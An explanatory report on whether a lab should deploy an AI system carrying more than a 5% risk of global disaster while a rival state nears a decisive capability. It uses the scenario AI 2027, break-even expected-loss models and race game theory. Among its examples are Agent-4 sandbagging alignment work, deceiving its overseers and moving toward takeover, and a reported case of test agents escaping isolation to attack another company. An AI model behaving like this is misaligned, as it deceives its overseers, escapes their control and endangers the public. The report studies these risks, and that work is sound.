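# Deploying an AI system with more than a 5% chance of disaster when a rival state is close to a decisive capability

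## What the decision is and what 5% means

A company may build an AI system that its own staff think could cause a global catastrophe, at a time when a rival state appears close to an AI capability that would settle the contest between that state and the company's own country. If the company waits, the rival may get there first, but if it deploys the system, humans may lose control of it. The decision involves both decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and the ethics and politics of imposing risk on people who never agreed to it. The usual example has the United States and China as the rivals. Without a rival, deploying a system with more than a 5% chance of disaster would be very hard to defend, so most of the argument is about what the rival can do and how soon.

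*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, depicts this choice. By September 2027, an American lab named OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and also handles the company's cybersecurity. The safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), as though the undisturbed copies had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover. But probes can raise false alarms, all the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the Chinese project, is two months behind.

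In *AI 2027*, the US government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain after a leak to the press. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because continuing to trust it carries "a serious chance of AI takeover". Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training, better monitoring and continuing at almost full speed. *AI 2027* then gives two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, a few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying fault, and humans lose control of their future. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Outside researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, OpenBrain shuts it down, and by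 December DeepCent has caught up.

The authors think slowing down was the better vote, though they do not offer that ending as a plan. In July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). None of this is evidence about real systems, since the authors decided in advance that Agent-4 was treacherous. The story is more useful for what the committee does not know when it votes. Nobody puts a number on the "serious chance", and nobody shows what China could do with two months. (The real gap looks longer: Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones.)

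Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) named the general dilemma the deployment problem. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one that moves too slowly may leave someone less cautious to cause it instead. Karnofsky compares developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine could endanger them all. He also warns that anyone weighing the two risks will be tempted to think their own system is the safer one. His slow developer mainly fears that a careless competitor's AI will go wrong, whereas OpenBrain's executives fear that a competitor's AI will work and obey Beijing. People often confuse these fears, but the second can come true only if the rival has solved the control problem that OpenBrain has not.

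Real labs now describe their position in much the same way. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) reported that AI leaders saw a choice between falling behind and losing control, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes.

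### Disaster, deployment and decisive capability

In this report, a disaster is an irreversible global catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of something similar, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

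Suppose instead that an AI system helps someone start a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and that societies rebuild within a generation. That would be horrific, and the lab should answer for it, but it falls outside the definition because people survive to recover and change course. If the pandemic might set off a war that ends civilization, the chance of that happening does count toward the 5%. Developers have often drawn the line much lower. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. A lab reporting a 5% chance of catastrophe in that sense would be admitting to a much less serious risk than the one considered here.

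The term "disaster" also excludes conquest by a rival state, even if it lasts a very long time. Rival domination means that the rival gains a decisive capability and uses it to impose its will, without a disaster. Some people would judge this nearly as bad as extinction and others far less bad, and that disagreement is too important to settle by using one word for both.

Deployment means putting a system to work where it can affect the world, whether its users are the public, a government or the lab's own engineers. Earlier in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain promises to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release only, so the British government remains uninformed. Under that definition, the oversight committee would have had no deployment to vote on. Yet Agent-4 guards the company's network and is about to design its own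 successor, and it could cause a disaster from either position without being released externally.

A frozen copy that researchers question in isolation is not deployed, as long as the isolation holds. A test that lets a system reach outside networks counts as deployment, even if the lab did not intend it to. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

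A decisive capability is one that would let its holder overpower or coerce all rivals before they could respond. Officials in the scenario wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. Suppose a state has a shorter advantage and can break into almost any network on earth for three months. Whether this is decisive depends on whether what it gains lasts after the three months end. The capability is decisive if the state can disable its opponents' nuclear forces or damage their AI programs so badly that they never catch up. If the opponents lose secrets and money but patch their systems and can still retaliate, the attacks are very damaging but not decisive.

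A lead is something else again: the time by which one side's best system is ahead of the other's. DeepCent's two months are a lead for OpenBrain. They put China roughly two months from an Agent-4 of its own, and an excellent research system is still some distance from a means of conquest. Even in the ending where OpenBrain gives up its lead, the result is a deadlock in cyberwarfare. (That ending also gives the American side five times as much computing power, which makes the deadlock easier to believe.)

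### How large a 5% risk is

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 5% chance of extinction means about 410 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8.2 billion), more than the population of the United States. This figure averages a 95% chance that the disaster doesn't happen and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Expected deaths allow comparison between risks with different probabilities and death tolls. The hypothetical pandemic above, also at 5%, comes to one million. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and it is a poor measure of a disaster in which humans permanently lose control but most of them stay alive.

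Regulators of dangerous industries tolerate only far smaller chances of disaster. In *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues used a 2016 survey of regulators' limits to judge Anthropic's policy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the most lenient maximum in the survey was 1 in 10,000 a year, which the UK Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later cut tenfold. The strictest, a Czech limit for hazardous facilities, was 1 in 10 billion a year. Many authorities also set a "broadly acceptable" level, generally about a hundred times below the maximum.

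These limits are annual, while the lab's 5% applies to a single decision, so they can't be compared directly. A plant operating at the most lenient limit would take about 500 years to accumulate a 5% chance of one such accident. The lab would take on a 5% chance with that one decision, and the resulting disaster would kill about eight million times as many people.

A lab could reasonably object that these limits assume a safe alternative. When a regulator refuses to license a chemical plant, the town goes without the plant, but a lab that waits still faces the rival. People live with higher risks than these limits allow when no regulator can remove the hazard. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1% a year for the chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills over 1,000 people without any help from AI. The industrial limits therefore cannot settle the question alone,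 but they show how heavily the case for deployment depends on the claim about the rival.

The 5% figure is a line for discussion and has no legal force. A lab at 4% would face nearly the same choice. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave no comparable percentage. It defined one misuse threshold as a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse and, more tentatively, the next as AI becoming "the primary source of risk" in a major area. Anderson-Samways and colleagues complained that experts could easily disagree about whether a system had crossed either threshold, and they recommended numerical limits on absolute risk. A number would help only if people agreed on how to arrive at it, and they don't agree on how to do that for this kind of risk.

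### What kind of number it is

A lab's 5% is a degree of belief, at least for now. An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 1 in 1,000 by counting houses and fires, but nobody has a record of past AI disasters to count from. Engineers can combine the failure rates of valves and pumps to get the failure rate of a reactor that has never failed, and physicists before the first atomic test calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. There is no well-tested theory for calculating an AI system's chance of escaping control from facts about the system. Someone who says "more than 5%" means that disaster seems more likely than blindly drawing a marked ball from a bag of 100 balls, five of them marked.

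Experts differ widely in how likely they think disaster is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% over the same period. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares human survival to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania.

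The broadest evidence on expert belief comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question covers all future AI advances, so a lab that sees more than a 5% chance of disaster from one system is assigning a single decision over half the risk that the median researcher in the latest survey assigns to all of them.

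There are good reasons to be cautious about the survey figures. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list from venues where those companies publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

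Wording also affects the answers a great deal. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, as Portfolio notes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection effects. Selection effects can be drastic. When organizers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the mean answer beforehand was 50.5%.

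*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. This adds little to the human surveys, because language models learn from human writing, which very likely includes reports of those surveys.

A degree of belief can still be well or badly founded, and a single figure can combine very different possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is 80% confident its alignment methods work, in which case deployment carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. It puts 20% on their having failed, in which case the chance is 30%. The overall chance is about 6%, but that is an average of two cases, and the lab does not know which one it is in. A test that could distinguish them would be very valuable, and the worried researchers in the scenario are asking for time to run one.

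### Taking the gamble more than once

A lab that accepts a 5% risk to stay ahead will probably face the same choice with its next system. If it takes five independent 5% risks, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. After fourteen such risks, the chance is just over 50%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the lab in the illustrative example deploys five systems in a row that all depend on the same alignment methods, the risks overlap because the methods work for all of them or for none. The combined chance of disaster is then about 17%, compared with 27% for five independent deployments at the same 6% risk. Rising capability increases the combined chance, since a later system can do more harm if the methods have failed.

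Winning one round also doesn't remove the reason for the next, as long as the rival keeps pace. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves from Agent-4 to Agent-5 within weeks. By then, DeepCent is three months behind and China is offering unprecedented concessions for a pause. The committee, delighted with its lead, gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

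## When expected value favors deploying

OpenBrain's committee never explicitly compared the danger from Agent-4 with the danger from DeepCent. A lab that wanted to justify deployment would need an argument like this:

1. If the lab waits, the rival state has a substantial chance of gaining a decisive capability first.
2. That would be very bad, because the rival's system might cause a disaster of its own, and because the rival could use a system that worked to dominate everyone else.
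3. Deploying now would make a rival victory much less likely.
4. When every option is dangerous, the lab should choose the one with the lowest expected loss, meaning the sum of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

Therefore, if the risk from the lab's own system is low enough, the lab should deploy it.

Some people reject the fourth premise because the gamble involves billions of people who never agreed to it. Even someone who accepts the premise needs to know how low the risk must be. The illustrative model below was made for this report and uses invented inputs, so its results are not estimates of any real risk.

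### The break-even risk

Count a disaster as a loss of 1, and a future with neither a disaster nor rival domination as a loss of 0. The model needs six quantities:

- d is the chance of disaster if the lab deploys now.
- d′ is the chance of disaster if the lab waits and then gets to deploy a safer version.
- q is the chance that the rival gets there first if the lab waits.
- s is the chance that deploying now prevents this.
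- r is the chance that the rival's own system causes a disaster.
- L is the loss from rival domination.

If the rival gets there first, its system causes a disaster with probability r, for a loss of 1. Otherwise the rival dominates, for a loss of L. The expected loss from a rival victory, H, is therefore:

H = r + (1 − r)L

If the lab waits, it faces that loss with probability q. With probability 1 − q, it gets to deploy the safer version, at a risk of d′. The expected loss from waiting is:

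qH + (1 − q)d′

If the lab deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability d. If it avoids one, the rival can still succeed, with probability q(1 − s). The expected loss from deploying is:

d + (1 − d)q(1 − s)H

The break-even risk is the value of d that makes these two losses equal:

break-even risk = [qsH + (1 − q)d′] / [1 − q(1 − s)H]

The lab does better by deploying below this figure and by waiting above it. The first term in the numerator, qsH, is the expected loss from the rival victories that deployment would prevent. The second, (1 − q)d′, is the risk the lab would otherwise run later. The denominator is close to 1 in both illustrative cases below, so it has little effect.

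| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Rival first if the lab waits (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deploying prevents this (s) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rival's system causes a disaster (r) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss from rival domination (L) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Lab's risk if it deploys later (d′) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss from a rival victory (H) | 0.36 | 0.145 |
| **Break-even risk** | **about 15%** | **about 4%** |
| **q needed to justify a 5% risk** | **about 14%** | **about 60%** |

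The break-even risk of disaster is (0.144 + 0.005) / 0.964, or about 15.5%, in case A and (0.03625 + 0.005) / 0.96375, or about 4.3%, in case B. A lab with a 5% risk should therefore deploy in case A and wait in case B, even though the rival has the same 50% chance of reaching the decisive capability first in both cases.

The last row shows the threshold for q when the lab's risk is 5%, which is (d − d′) / [sH − d′ + d(1 − s)H]. In case A, a one-in-seven chance of a rival victory is enough to justify deployment. In case B, the lab would have to believe that the rival would more likely than not win if the lab waited. The formula doesn't show whether intelligence about a rival could support either figure.

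The two cases differ in three inputs, and changing any one of them reverses the conclusion in case B. The break-even risk rises to about 6% if s is raised to 0.8, about 7% if r is raised to 0.2, and about 8% if L is raised to 0.2.

A lab can't assume that s is high, because having a better system doesn't by itself stop anyone else from building one. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays in the race even after OpenBrain builds Agent-5. If deployment does nothing to stop the rival, s is 0 and the break-even risk falls to about 0.6% in case A and 0.5% in case B. A lab that can't explain how its deployment would stop the rival, such as by cyberattack or better defenses, has almost no case for running a 5% risk.

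Both cases also assume that waiting would cut the lab's risk from 5% to 1%, which may be optimistic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system whose risk falls by 10% a year as safety work continues. At that rate, going from 5% to 1% would take about 15 years, far longer than a two-month lead allows. If waiting only brings the risk down to 4%, the break-even risk in case B rises to about 6%, so the lab should deploy after all.

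In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress much faster once a deployable system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use its abilities for alignment work. He therefore thinks the first months of a pause at that stage improve safety more than the same months earlier or later, and his models often favor a pause of months or a few years. If he is right, a lab could use its lead to make the system safer, lowering d′ considerably without raising q very much. His models assume this faster progress, and nobody has measured it on a system of this kind.

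### When the rival is just as dangerous

The two dangers in Premise 2 work differently. If the rival's system is as likely to cause a disaster as the lab's, waiting may not protect anyone. Tan (2025) builds on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modeling two players racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The winner gets nearly everything, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe ruins both. Because the harm from a catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when a player decides whether to go first. In Tan's model, making the potential catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow the race.

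In a simple case of the break-even model, the rival will certainly deploy if the lab waits (q = 1), the lab's deployment will certainly stop the rival (s = 1), and the two systems are equally dangerous (r = d). Deploying then has an expected loss of d, and waiting has an expected loss of d + (1 − d)L. Deploying is better whenever L is above zero, even if d is 90%.

The cancellation depends heavily on those certainties. If q drops to 0.5, L is 0.05, d′ is 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the lab should deploy only if its risk is below about 6%. A lab can ignore its own contribution to the danger only if someone else is very nearly certain to build the system anyway.

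### How bad rival domination would be

People who agree on every fact about the two AI systems can still disagree about L. In case A, moving L from 0 to 1 takes the break-even risk from about 9% to 45%. In case B, it goes from about 3% to 34%. (Case A stays above 5% even when L is 0, because a 20% chance that the rival's system causes a disaster is reason enough to get ahead of it.)

We can make L concrete by counting only deaths among people now alive. On that measure, case B's value of 0.05 makes rival domination as bad as about 410 million deaths, and case A's 0.2 makes it as bad as 1.6 billion. Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps over 100 million, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. A hundred million deaths is about 1.2% of the people alive today, which gives an L of 0.012. A repeat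 could be several times worse than that, because the world had far fewer people then and a count of deaths leaves out everyone who lived in terror. Still, someone who expects a brutal occupation that ends within a few decades would struggle to justify a value of 0.2.

A higher value usually depends on the domination lasting. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asked whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident.

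A rival with a decisive capability might avoid both of the ways those regimes ended, because no other state could defeat it in war and change from within could become harder. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that technology could improve surveillance, help a regime control its citizens' behavior, and extend rulers' lives so that successions cause less trouble. These are reasons to think domination could last longer than it used to, but they don't establish that it would last forever.

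In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess and repeated it on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours thinks the chance of truly perpetual totalitarianism is much lower.

Neither estimate can be used directly in the model, which uses the chance that domination would be permanent if a rival gained a decisive capability and used it. Caplan's 5% covers every route to world totalitarianism, including those unrelated to AI, and it is an average that includes futures in which no state ever gains such a capability. The chance used in the model could be far higher than 5%, and it depends partly on which state the rival is and who governs it.

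Permanence matters most to longtermists, who think the most important moral consideration is how present choices affect the far future. For them, a disaster destroys nearly all the value the future could have had, while a defeat that ends after a century may destroy very little of it. Their L is roughly the chance that domination becomes permanent multiplied by the share of the future's value that permanent domination would destroy. If those figures are 10% and 90%, L is 0.09. In case B, any L above about 0.08 makes a 5% risk worth taking, so a change of a few percentage points in the chance of permanence could reverse a longtermist's conclusion.

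Even a temporary tyranny can matter to a longtermist if humanity doesn't have long to live. According to *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk per century stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach 84% over a thousand years, and a sixth of humanity's expected future would fall within the first century. A tyranny that lasted for that century and made life half as valuable would destroy about a twelfth of the future's expected value, so L would again be about 0.08. If the risk instead fell close to zero after this century, the expected future would be vast and the same tyranny would barely affect L.

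### Whether defeat could be as bad as extinction

Domination may be less bad than extinction, though some people put the two on the same level. People under a permanent dictatorship might still have friendships, families and work they care about, and future generations would exist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts both permanent dystopia and extinction as existential catastrophes, but outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Someone who thinks lives under such a dictatorship would contain more suffering than good could reasonably set L above 1.

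Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how leaders might accept a risk of extinction to avoid losing a war. Military leaders might estimate a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of defeat if they don't. Because people often see their wars as struggles for existence, rational leaders may take the 10% chance. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a warning about decisions that make sense for each side but are disastrous for everyone.

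In this example, deploying can be worth the risk even if defeat is less bad than extinction. If we count only disaster and defeat without a disaster as losses, a 10% risk would be worth taking once L exceeded about 0.1, provided the weapons were certain to prevent defeat. If they only halved the chance of defeat, L would have to exceed about 0.18. Many leaders would probably think losing their country is at least that bad. The 99% is more doubtful, because it is far higher than any estimate a lab is likely to be able to defend.

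Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study devices built into AI chips that would let countries check whether others were keeping to an agreement. Their model assumes that losing an AI race is as bad for a state as a catastrophe. They admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably "prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". This seems right for most states and most conquerors, because a people that survives conquest can sometimes recover.

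Fear of defeat can discourage a state from starting a race, but it can also push a state to take greater risks in a race already under way. Aarne and Petrie note that if states saw defeat as less bad, they could be more willing to break an agreement and race, because they would have less to lose. In the break-even model, seeing defeat as less bad makes the lab less willing to deploy. The effects differ because Aarne and Petrie's states can stay in an agreement that keeps both sides safe, whereas the lab believes that its rival is already close to winning.

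Other models of AI races make the comparison explicit. One is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states could rationally agree to halt work on superintelligence. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C for a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe loss is therefore W worse than a safe win, and a catastrophe is 1 + C worse, so L is W / (1 + C). If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is as bad as a victory is good, L is 0.5. For L to fall to case B's 0.05 in the same race, a catastrophe has to be 19 times as bad as a victory is good. Roussel and colleagues let C go above 1 because extinction could be far worse for a state than any strategic gain is good. Capping C at 1 in a winner-takes-all race means assuming that defeat is at least half as bad as extinction.

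Davidson (2025) goes further in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He leans toward thinking that an AI system seizing control of the world would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to do so. Developers train AI systems to be honest and kind and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. The people most willing to seize the world are also likely to be unusually ruthless, and some might be vengeful or sadistic.

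Davidson himself raises the main objection: if an AI system has seized power, its training has failed in at least one very serious way, and its values may be much worse than today's systems suggest. He also expects future systems to learn more from automated tasks that reward success and less from training in kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled earlier discussions concluding that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

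Davidson's argument applies most directly to disasters in which humans lose control but survive. It gives much weaker support to the claim that domination would be worse than extinction, because people killed by an AI would benefit little from its good character. The argument also concerns conquest by a small group of unusually cruel people, and not every rival state fits that description. His note gives a reason to take values of L near 1 seriously when the likely conqueror is a personal dictatorship and the likely disaster is a loss of control that people survive.

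### Whose losses count

L also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A national leader may care mainly about the people of one country or alliance. Suppose the alliance has 1 billion people, and rival domination would be 30% as bad as death for each of them and 3% as bad for each of the other 7.2 billion people. A leader who counts only the alliance sets L at 0.3, while someone who counts everybody equally gets about 0.06. With case B's other inputs, the break-even risk is about 11% for the leader and just under 5% for the person who counts everybody. Only the leader would accept a 5% risk, even though they agree about the systems and the harm to each person.

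Most of the people in this example have little to gain from deploying the system. The disaster would kill them too, and a rival victory would change their lives much less. In Tan's two-player model, even a player that fully counts its own losses from a catastrophe ignores the other player's, which are half the total. If we also count uninvolved countries, the share that a leader ignores could be much larger.

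A government that fears for its own survival will accept still more risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the highest risk worth taking depends on how fast safety improves and how dangerous the world is in the meantime. If the system's risk falls by 10% a year and humanity faces a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes, the limit is about 1%. A government that thinks its own annual chance of destruction is 1% would accept about 9%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity and that actors who value their own survival would accept more. It assumes that deploying a safe system ends the background danger, much as a very high s does here.

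A shareholder can lose at most the value of the investment. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If the rival's success would wipe out 60% of a firm's future profits, its shareholders' L is 0.6. If it would bankrupt the firm, their L is 1, because the shares would be worth nothing, just as they would after a disaster.

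Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no other reason to fear a disaster. A firm that expects its rival to stand still will keep advancing as long as its profits grow faster, in percentage terms, than the danger accumulates. In a single gamble, it would accept a 5% chance of losing everything for a rise in profits of a little over 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead considers a hypothetical social planner who looks after everyone's welfare and would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction. Real shareholders would also die in an extinction, so they have reasons for caution beyond the value of their shares. But a lab that describes bankruptcy as a security threat may be using a shareholder's value for L in an argument about humanity's interests.

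People also differ over whether future generations count at all. Bostrom's analysis considers only people already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by ending aging. On those figures, launching it immediately gives people longer expected lives than never launching it if its chance of killing everyone is below 97%. That threshold compares launching immediately only with never launching, not with launching later.

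Under Bostrom's assumptions, L depends on who gets the medicine. If a victorious rival kept it from everyone else, a person who would otherwise have lived 1,400 years would lose 1,360 of them, or 97% of the loss from immediate death. If the rival shared it, the same person might lose little except political freedom. The break-even model also leaves out the benefits of a successful deployment. Including the lives that an earlier launch could save would raise the risk worth taking, even without a rival.

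### What the model leaves out

In the model, a rival victory is always complete. A real rival might gain enough power to seize a disputed territory or dictate trade terms, but not enough to overthrow a government on another continent. The lab's system could also do serious harm without causing a disaster. Aarne and Petrie argue that a yes-or-no model can still handle mixed outcomes, because some single probability of the worst outcome would lead to the same decision. The arithmetic works, but an L of 0.05 could describe either a certain but mild defeat or a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, and a lab would need quite different evidence for each.

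The model also includes no loss from a victory by the lab's own side. An executive or a president who gained a decisive capability could use it against people at home, and Davidson's worries about ruthless individuals also apply to them. Leaving out this loss favors early deployment, since waiting might give time to set up checks on whoever controls the system.

The inputs are also linked. A deployment that could stop the rival would probably give the system access to military networks or permission to attack foreign computers, either of which would give it more ways to cause a disaster. Tight restrictions would lower both d and s. Waiting longer lowers d′ and raises q. A lab that picks the best plausible value for each input separately may describe a deployment that nobody could carry out.

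The two systems' risks are probably correlated too, because both sides may depend on similar alignment methods. Take the illustrative lab from earlier, whose 6% overall risk combined a 0.1% risk if its methods work with a 30% risk if they don't. Suppose the rival's system has the same risk as the lab's in each situation, and q, s and L are as in case B. If the methods work, deploying has an expected loss of about 0.014 and waiting about 0.026 (with d′ at 0.1%), so the lab should deploy. If they don't work, deploying has an expected loss of about 0.36 and waiting about 0.17 (with d′ at 1%), so it should wait.

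Finally, the model fixes the rival's chance of success in advance. Roussel and colleagues list a similar limitation of their own model, in which each state chooses only once. A real rival can watch the lab and may speed up if the lab deploys, or hold back if it doesn't.

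## What changes when the rival reasons the same way

A lab's actions can change q, the chance that the rival reaches the decisive capability first if the lab waits, because the rival is making the same calculation.

Suppose two labs in rival countries both face case B. Each has a system with a 5% risk and puts q at 50%. Both should wait, because deploying with a 5% risk makes sense in case B only if q is above about 60%. Then one lab gives its system access to a military network for a trial. Analysts on the other side take this as a sign of full deployment and raise their estimate of q to 65%. Their own lab now does better by deploying, so it starts to prepare. The first lab notices the preparations and raises its estimate too. Neither system has become safer, but both labs now have an argument for taking the risk. If both deploy and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster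 is almost 10%.

Haste could also lead a rival to give up, if it decided it was too far behind. Several researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when states or labs will race. Their models contain no data about real labs, so the percentages they produce are not forecasts. The models are more useful for identifying which assumption a conclusion depends on.

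### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.95 has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

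Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster), and plays the same role as L in the break-even model. A high µ means talent and resources mostly decide the race, while a low µ means a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

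Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team sets its safety level at µ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is above 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it sets its safety level at x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1.
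- If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its capability advantage over the second-best team.

The last formula comes from the runner-up's incentive to undercut the best team on safety. Suppose the best team is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.6, and the best team's safety level is 0.5. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, which gives it a payoff of about 0.2. Accepting defeat gives it 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. If the best team were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its safety level enough to win.

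The table shows the resulting chance of disaster for illustrative inputs, with µ set to 2. At that value, dropping every precaution gives the same advantage as a capability gain of half the full range.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

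Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know gains little from cutting its safety level slightly, because it probably isn't in a close contest, and the cut adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, gains much more from cutting safety. In the second row, though, complete information is slightly safer than private information, because at low enmity even a small advantage lets the best team take full precautions.

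A lab that hopes to keep its risk down to 5% needs a safety level of 0.95. When everyone knows everything and enmity is 1, the best team can maintain that level only if it leads by at least 0.95, nearly as much as a rival could gain by abandoning safety altogether. When enmity is 0.2, the value of L in case A, a lead of 0.19 is enough.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now compare their systems on public tests, which may have moved them toward the more dangerous conditions. But ignorance helps in the model partly because the teams can't go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way states count planes or missiles. Two governments could misjudge the balance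 of power and enter a war that each expects to win. Keeping a rival in the dark might therefore reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety while making war more likely.

### When a worse disaster doesn't slow the race

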